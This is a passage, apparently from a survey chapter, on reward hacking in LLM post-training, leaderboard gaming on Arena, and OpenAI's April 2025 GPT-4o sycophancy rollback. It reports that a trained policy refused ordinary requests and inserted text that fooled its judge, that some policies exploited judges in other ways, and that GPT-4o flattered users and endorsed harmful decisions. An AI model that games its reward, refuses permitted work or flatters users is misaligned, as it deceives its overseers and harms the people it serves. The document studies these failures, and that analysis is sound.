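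Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the connection directly at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the same design as Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they trained smaller judges on its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score, while others gave one immediately.

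| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Failed to reach high levels |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |
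| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |

Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is multiplied by 100 here. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, produced opposite results. In every case the policies eventually received nearly the highest possible reward from the judge that trained them, so it was impossible to tell from the reward curve whether training had succeeded.

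The success in the last two rows was also misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. The small judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning closely enough for the policy to exploit a weakness that both shared.

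A less accurate judge can also train a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings matched the reference labels less often than the verdicts did in all four settings, but they led to higher-scoring policies in seven of eight comparisons.

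The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. If six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and training can't favour one tied answer over another. Zhang and colleagues graded the policies with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that had supplied none of the rewards but comes from the same family as the training judge. Most of the gains were small.

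### High agreement and the wrong choice

A judge can agree well with a reference overall and still choose badly between answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt have 0.2 and 0.1. A judge scores them 0.8 and 0.9, then 0.1 and 0.2. Its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with true quality because it rates answers to the easy prompt higher than answers to the hard one, but it picks the worse answer to each prompt.

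Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in 5,000 prompts from Arena, each with four answers to choose from. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

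To measure the practical effect, Landesberg calculated

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice}-\text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best answer}-\text{quality of a random choice}}.$$

GPT-5 recovered 21% of the gap between a random choice and the best answer. If four answers were worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice would average 0.74, and 21% recovery would raise that to just under 0.78. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. It used only about 20 different scores, so roughly two-thirds of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

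Other judges on a sample of 500 prompts showed the same gap to different degrees.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Easy cases can greatly raise a judge's correlation with reference scores. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set of answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though it was no better at separating the similar answers. The reference scores came with the dataset and are only a proxy for quality.

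When the judge compared answers directly instead of scoring them, the share of ties on 7,000 pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 very easy pairs inflated both recovery figures. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

Landesberg did not train any policies, but the result still bears on training. The part of a judge's score that contributes most to its overall correlation here is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it has no effect on KL-penalised training.

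### A different judge, or several

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate with a model that took no part in training, but this may achieve little. Liu and colleagues tested their refusing policy on the second version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, different prompts, and comparisons in place of scores. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A Llama policy trained with a judge that compares pairs scored even higher, at 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, and it also relied on text that misled the judge. Policies built on Qwen models did not reach such scores, so not every exploit carries over to a new judge.

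A panel of judges helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the error of an average. If *J* judges each have an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

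*J*_eff is the number of independent judges that would do as well as the actual panel. For a panel of nine, it is nine if the judges are uncorrelated and falls to one if they are perfectly correlated.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language-model judges on a task with known labels. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items (about 50), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

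Optimisation makes the remaining error more harmful because it favours answers that the whole panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a developer picks the best of *K* answers by a panel's average score, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, where *v* is the variance of the panel's average error. The proof assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution and that the panel doesn't overrate the prompt's answers on average. With 16 answers and a standard deviation of 1 for each judge's error, the limit is 2.36 for one judge, 0.79 for nine judges with independent errors, and 1.60 for nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391.

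Automated judges on a panel can agree because they make the same errors, just as human judges can. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the panel's scores alone can reveal such errors, so the developer needs outside evidence of quality.

An outside measure used to check a panel of judges will contain errors too. Subtracting it from every judge's score makes its errors look like a mistake that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures that work differently, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge. If the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, comparing the results cancels the measures' errors and leaves those of the panel.

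### Written criteria and outside checks

Detailed criteria (rubrics) make judges more consistent with a reference but don't stop a policy from exploiting them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, criteria written by the gold judge raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. Policies trained against the fine-tuned version of that judge still learned to score well with it at the expense of their scores from the gold judge. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn about the refusing policy's tactics, but the judge still failed to detect them.

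Human labels can correct a bias that developers already suspect. Li and colleagues collected human judgements of pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, then measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points. Changing the prompt did not reduce it, and having the judge reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

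Checks that don't involve a judge can find unanticipated damage. After training against Gnani.AI's judge, the policy improved by 13.2 points on a programming test and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro. But on tasks that required a short phrase copied from a passage, its scores fell by 24 to 38 points, mostly because it wrapped the phrase in a sentence. On translation, the share of answers in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% when the target language was English, and the policy often copied the source text. When the researchers rewarded short reasoning, the policy stopped reasoning, but its score from the judge kept improving because the judge's input didn't include the reasoning.

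The same kind of check works when developers optimise a prompt instead of the model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a defect-identification system in which the revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of the system's explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

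Verifiable answers can also become part of the reward, but they may carry less weight than developers intend. Raj and colleagues had a program check the answers for 30% of their prompts and used the judge for the rest. When all 16 answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, the training software discarded the group because comparing them provided nothing to learn from. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 right in 44% of groups. The software discarded 35% to 49% of the program-checked groups and none of the judge's, because the judge always had to rank one answer above another. The program's share of the training signal fell to about 20%, and the researchers stopped the run after 30 steps. They calculate that using only problems of intermediate difficulty would have cut the discards to less than a tenth.

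## Audits of public leaderboards built on user votes

Developers can let the public grade their models on Arena, which began in 2023 as the university project Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. Voters write their own prompts and usually had no part in training the models they judge. However, an Arena score may not be an independent check, because developers can test models there before release, see the conversations their models take part in, and train on the data they collect to raise their scores.

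### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor can vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", or keep chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose comparisons because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scale. They also filter out conversations that name a model or its maker.

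Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, giving each language model one score, and converts the scores to Elo points. Some pairs are compared far more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. If one pair appears ten times as often as another, each vote on it counts a tenth as much. Frequent appearances therefore make a model's score more precise but do not in themselves raise it.

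For a model that plays *n* battles against equally strong opponents, the standard error of the score is about 347/√*n* Elo points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Chiang and colleagues' paper accounts for this error by defining a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Suppose three models score 1300, 1295 and 1270, each with an interval of 10 points either side. The top two share first place because their intervals overlap. The last one's interval ends at 1280, below both of the others, so it ranks third.

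Arena had about 240,000 votes in January 2024. By June 2026 it was reporting more than 82 million votes and over 10 million users a month.

A developer can target a high score in three main ways: training on Arena's prompts and votes, testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest, or tuning the style of the answers to voters' taste. All three can produce a model that voters like better, so it is hard to separate gaming from improvement.

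### What the auditors found

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million Arena battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere and another at the Allen Institute for AI, both of which enter models on the leaderboard. The study grew out of Cohere's complaint that one of its open models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. A competitor therefore did the audit, though the paper discloses Cohere's role and much of its data is public.

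Arena removes battles with unreleased models from the data it publishes. To find these models, Singh and colleagues used a script to collect 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompt each model for its identity. They identified 64 unreleased models, including 27 from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta in a smaller search of Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. Prompting a model for its identity is an imperfect method, since responses from several of Arena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT.

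Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. In its published reply, Arena said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere since the start of 2025. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear and that a small laboratory could easily have missed it.

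### Why the best of several scores is too high

Every Arena score contains random error, so a developer that submits several variants and publishes only the highest score selects partly for luck. This is an example of regressional Goodhart. Singh and colleagues prove that the highest of *N* scores has a higher expected value than a typical one whenever the scores vary.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports an experiment on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Publishing only the higher score would have put the model 8.5 points above the average of its two results.

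Arena objected, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the results gave no sign that the models differed. (Arena gives the lower score as 1054.) With intervals of about 20 points either side, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the complaint that a developer with two entries can keep whichever scores higher by chance.

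The size of the gain depends on how much the variants differ. For *N* identical variants, Singh and colleagues estimate the gain by multiplying the standard error of each score by √(2 log *N*), the approximation that Aouad and colleagues used for the best of several outputs. For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives 17.7 points. This slightly overestimates the gain, because the best of 50 normal draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, not the 2.8 that the formula gives. Using 2.25 reduces the gain to 14.3 points. Arena's own estimate for the same case is about 11 points.

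Real variants differ, so the last two columns of the table assume that the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table uses the exact averages for normal draws and 3,000 votes per variant.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Differing variants: gain from luck | Differing variants: real gain with voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 10.8 |
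| 10 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 29.3 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 3.8 | 38.1 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 42.9 |

When the variants differ this much, most of the gain reflects voters' real preference for the chosen model. Arena makes this argument in its defence and adds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as inflation. Both accounts are incomplete, because the score is a fair measure of votes, but the developer has selected for charm if that is mainly how the variants differ.

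*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent estimates of its simulated effect. A summary box puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and the appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The appendix sets out the calculation, which supports the smaller figure. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, compared with 27 for the smaller claim. Arena complained that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary choice of spread. The 50-point figure also depends on an assumed spread, and there is little real evidence of what the spread should be. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, but a single pair is too little data to estimate the spread reliably.

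The effect of luck on a score also shrinks as new votes come in. Suppose luck makes a model's score 14.3 points too high after 3,000 pre-release votes, and Arena pools these with votes cast after release. The excess falls to 8.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000. The real difference between variants remains. Luck therefore matters most on launch day, when a new model's rank makes news.

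Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had the opportunity to choose among its 27 variants by score. They did not see the variants' private scores, so they could not show how many points Meta gained from doing so.

### Training on the leaderboard's data

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the site sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only a fifth of the data on its own battles. Developers also get more data by entering more variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that open models had a share of 40.9%, not 8.8%. The two sides' numbers differ little, since the shares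 for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. They disagree over whether models such as Meta's Llama, which has public weights but a restrictive licence, count as open.

To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one of Cohere's 7-billion-parameter models three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the three resulting models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose prompts Arena's researchers selected from user requests. A version of GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

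| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 Elo points. That is far more than a developer could expect from picking the best of 50 similar variants. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and raise the question of overfitting.

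The experiment shows that examples from Arena help on prompts from Arena, but it doesn't establish overfitting. The models learned by supervised fine-tuning, not from votes, and no person judged the results. Arena stressed in its reply that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an automated judge, so a 112% improvement there doesn't imply the same gain on the live site. Rankings on the two correlate at 98.6%, but that figure describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained to do well on this kind of prompt. Liu and colleagues' refusing policy, for example, also did well on a version of Arena-Hard.

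MMLU is also a poor control. A model can get much better at explaining, following instructions or writing code without knowing more facts, and its MMLU score would hardly change. A fairer test, which Singh and colleagues did not run, would use open-ended prompts from outside Arena and judges who are experts and have time to check the answers. If the model trained on Arena data also won on that test, the gain would be general.

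### Models that stop playing

Singh and colleagues also object to how Arena retires models. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer over seven weeks, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models had largely stopped appearing in battles, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring models can distort scores because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that a model's strength stays the same, but the mix of prompts changes. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was retired in 2023 keeps a score that mostly reflects its English. Its old battles also continue to affect its former opponents' scores. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others, but the simulation used extreme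 win rates. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% on the second. Singh and colleagues also show that rankings become unreliable if the models split into groups that are never compared with each other, but they don't show that this had happened on Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning a model for Arena's voters came in early April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went straight to second place. Users were puzzled because the model available to them seemed worse than several ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

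In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena confirmed that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It added that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that anyone could read the winning answers, and said it would add the publicly available version to the site.

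The problem was that Meta released a different model to the public from the one that earned the score. Training for human preference was not itself the problem, since that is what RLHF does. The second place was genuine for the model that voters saw. Meta thought it worthwhile to build a version for conversation, which is some evidence of what it expected voters to reward. We can't tell how much the two versions differed in true quality, because nobody in this account measured it apart from voters' and users' impressions.

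### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. They also asked it to retire equal shares of open and proprietary models, list all retired models, and choose pairs to reduce uncertainty.

Arena has adopted some of these changes. Under its current rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. It also keeps a public list of models that are no longer included in comparisons. A developer that opens a model to Arena's users shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. Maverick would have broken this rule if Meta had given Arena's users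 this kind of early access.

The main complaint still applies, because developers may still test several anonymous variants, withdraw any of them, and learn the scores privately. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. The preliminary label accounts for luck, which fades anyway, but not for the selection of variants based on whatever pleases voters.

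Arena's finances now depend partly on the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how its users respond to their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. No evidence here suggests that paying customers get better ranks, and Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data. The more immediate effect is that developers can pay to study the voters whose approval they want.

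### Correcting reward models with Arena scores

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use Arena's scores directly in training in *CHARM*. They noticed that reward models rate some language models far above their standing on Arena. For example, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences, sometimes got higher rewards than much stronger models. The overrated models had all gone through preference training, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit weaknesses that many reward models share.

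CHARM treats Arena as the correct standard. It takes an overrated model *O* and a reference model *R*, has both answer the same prompts, and scores the answers with the reward model. It then looks for a single offset Δ that brings the reward model's average predicted win rate into line with the one implied by the two models' Elo ratings:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^{O}+\Delta-s_i^{R}\big)\approx\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}.$$

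Here *s* is the reward model's score for an answer to prompt *i*, and *E* is an Arena rating. Suppose the reward model gives *O* an 80% chance of winning on every prompt, but the Arena ratings imply 40%. The score gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, but to match the ratings it should be log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so Δ is −1.8. Real gaps vary between prompts, so with an offset of this size, an answer from *O* that led by 1 point becomes the loser of its pair, while one that led by 3 still wins. The reward model then trains on the relabelled pairs.

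Zhu and colleagues corrected five reward models this way, using 20,000 prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the reference. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had overrated Gemma most, improved from 68.7 to 73.9 on the chat portion of RM-Bench and from 69.9 to 71.5 overall. Training it on the same pairs without the correction barely changed its scores, so the gain came from the Arena ratings and not from the extra training. The reward model that was initially closest to the Arena ratings got slightly worse, falling from 66.3 to 66.0. After DPO on data from the corrected Skywork model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 2.4 points on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check.

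These benchmark results are stronger evidence than Zhu and colleagues' other finding, that the corrected reward model agrees better with Arena's ratings, because the method was designed to produce that agreement. The correction is also crude, since an Elo rating contains no information about individual answers and the method therefore takes the same amount off every answer that *O* wrote, right or wrong.

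Fitting a reward model to Arena votes, as Wen and colleagues did, puts the voters' errors into the reward. CHARM does the same through the leaderboard's ratings. If voters overrate confident answers, models that write them get higher ratings, and CHARM's correction makes the reward model score those models' answers higher. A developer who trains a policy on the corrected rewards and then enters it on Arena will mistake any error the rewards share with the voters for progress. The method may still be worth using, since it removes errors peculiar to one reward model, but the developer can no longer use Arena to check the policy.

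### Live votes and fixed tests

Arena's founders had good reasons to prefer live votes to fixed tests. Chiang and colleagues point out that fixed tests leak into training data over time, that their questions are rarely open-ended, and that many real tasks have no answer key. Arena's users keep submitting new prompts, and there is no answer key for a model to memorise. Chiang and colleagues also report that users' votes agree well with expert raters' votes.

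Many of Arena's prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month shrank the data by about 20% on average. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word, or 9% counting near-copies.

Repetition on this scale offers a limited advantage. Suppose 9% of a month's prompts are repeats, and a developer prepares for them so well that its model wins all of them and half of the rest. Its overall win rate rises from 50% to 54.5%, a gain of about 31 Elo points. That would move a model several places in a crowded field. By comparison, a leaked answer key can take a model from failing a fixed test to a perfect score. Old prompts are also most useful for predicting what users will ask next, and learning from them to handle common requests well is not cheating.

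Unlike fixed tests, live voting is open to anyone, and a voter who works out which model is which can vote for a favourite. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, limits votes per internet address and looks for suspicious patterns. Singh and colleagues nevertheless cite evidence from Min and colleagues (2025) that organised voting can inflate a model's rank.

New prompts make live votes harder to game by memorising answers, but no harder to game by pleasing voters, because they don't correct errors in the voters' judgement. In the notation used earlier, a test with an answer key measures true quality *T* on a narrow set of tasks, and a developer can defeat it by obtaining the key. Arena measures *T* + *B* on a much wider set. A developer can raise *B* without knowing any prompts in advance, because voters' tastes carry over from one prompt to the next. For example, Bhattacharjee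 and colleagues found that Arena's users favour agreement even with invalid claims about morals or relationships.

Arena has tried to remove some of *B* statistically. Its style control, introduced in 2024, adds the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley-Terry regression and estimates how the models would rank if these were equal. Like Dubois and colleagues' correction for length, it covers only the features its designers thought to include. It also treats a bulleted list that makes a weak answer look better the same as one that makes a good answer clearer.

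More recently, Arena has added measures that don't rely on votes alone. In March 2026 it published results from BullshitBench, which tests whether models object to questions built on nonsense. According to Arena, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models. A model that doesn't object can give a confident, detailed answer that a hurried voter might prefer. In July 2026 Arena launched a version of its leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. Comparing its rankings with those based on votes alone could show which models rank highly because of answers that are popular but wrong, provided the fact-checking doesn't repeat the voters' mistakes.

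Arena has dropped pairwise votes for ranking agents, which carry out long tasks such as software engineering or financial analysis. Arena says agents become harder to evaluate as their tasks grow longer and more varied. Its agent leaderboard draws on millions of sessions in which people used agents for their own jobs. Arena uses a method it calls causal tracing, which treats an agent as a system of several components, and derives the rankings from observations of those sessions. The scores could then better reflect whether the work got done. But if the main sign of success in a session is that the user seemed satisfied, the old bias from user votes could return.

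## OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

Developers also measure user approval privately when deciding whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly because users who had tried the new version liked it. Within days the company withdrew the update because it flattered people and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company trained, tested and launched the update.

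OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one of the model endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

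### Several rewards at once

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects the result. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

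$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y).$$

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users rate a single answer with these buttons, so the rating is not a comparison. A user who approves of a flattering answer has usually not seen a candid answer to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI fitted a reward model to predict these ratings. In such a model, the probability of a thumbs-up could be σ(*r*(*x*, *y*)), which depends on only one answer.

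OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". A signal can lose influence this way even if its scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. The table shows how the ideal policy at β = 0.1 changes as the thumbs signal's share of the total weight grows.

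| Weight on the thumbs signal | Net lead of the flattering answer | Effect on its odds against the candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | Divided by 148 |
| 20% | −0.2 | Divided by 7.4 |
| 30% | −0.05 | Divided by 1.6 |
| 40% | +0.1 | Multiplied by 2.7 |
| 50% | +0.25 | Multiplied by 12 |

OpenAI's way of building updates made such a shift harder to notice. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. The candidates for April included better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. If a flattering answer's reward starts 0.5 below a competing answer's and three changes each raise it by 0.2, any one change leaves it 0.3 behind, but all three together put it 0.1 ahead.

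Who judges the answer may also matter. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs ratings fit that description because users rate answers to their own prompts, including answers that flatter them.

### What the launch tests measured

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before launch.

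| Check | What it covered | Did it depend on user approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Not disclosed | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| Spot checks by expert staff | How the model felt in use and whether it fitted the Model Spec | No | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
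| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Yes | Positive |

In an A/B test, a developer gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their results with those of users who still have the old one. Thumbs ratings were among the measures OpenAI compared, so it used them both as a reward in training and to test the result. The other measures also came from ChatGPT users, who were likely to enjoy the same things as the users who had supplied the ratings. Comparisons are known to have been used only in this evaluation.

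*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes a third use of user approval, which helped OpenAI choose the model as well as train and test it. Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Of these, a version that staff called HH did best in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

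A large A/B test can measure approval very precisely. Suppose 50% of people using the old version return the next day, compared with 51% of people using the new one. With 100,000 people in each group, that difference is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But adding more users would not show whether people returned for better answers or for more praise.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI says some of them were worried about the model's tone and style, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created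 a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the channel existed before the launch, as the article's order of events implies, OpenAI's report understates the warning.

None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed models to avoid it in the Model Spec. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

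OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' impressions, and it launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the review that concerned the model's manner and clearly did not depend on user approval. Lambert points out that new models often feel odd and that it is hard to tell what, if anything, is wrong with them, so the impressions may look more decisive in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case can't show how reliable such warnings are.

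### How well the evidence supports OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Researchers could test it with an ablation, retraining the model without the thumbs signal but with everything else unchanged and measuring whether the sycophancy disappears, but OpenAI has published no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that staff found the "culprit", too much weight on exchanges that users liked, but they give no measurements.

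OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The system message may have contributed too. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with one that had "unintended behavior effects", which would be a fault in the model's instructions rather than its training.

The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. This makes OpenAI's explanation less complete, because a reward signal introduced in April cannot have caused sycophancy in a model released in March, though earlier use of the same feedback might have. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of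 the rollback, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI has also not disclosed what its main reward signal consisted of. If it was a reward model fitted to paid annotators' comparisons, the comparisons were limiting sycophancy and user ratings were overriding them. The incident is therefore poor evidence against training on comparisons, but much better evidence against relying on approval, including side-by-side preferences, to decide whether a model is ready. Even so, OpenAI published no figure for how much more sycophantic HH was than GG, so the size of the error the A/B tests missed is unknown.

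Lambert attributes the episode to mistakes in training and evaluation. Lambert disputes a harsher reading, common among well-respected people in the field, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash, and says that the staff who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories were not concerned with increasing user retention.

### What OpenAI changed

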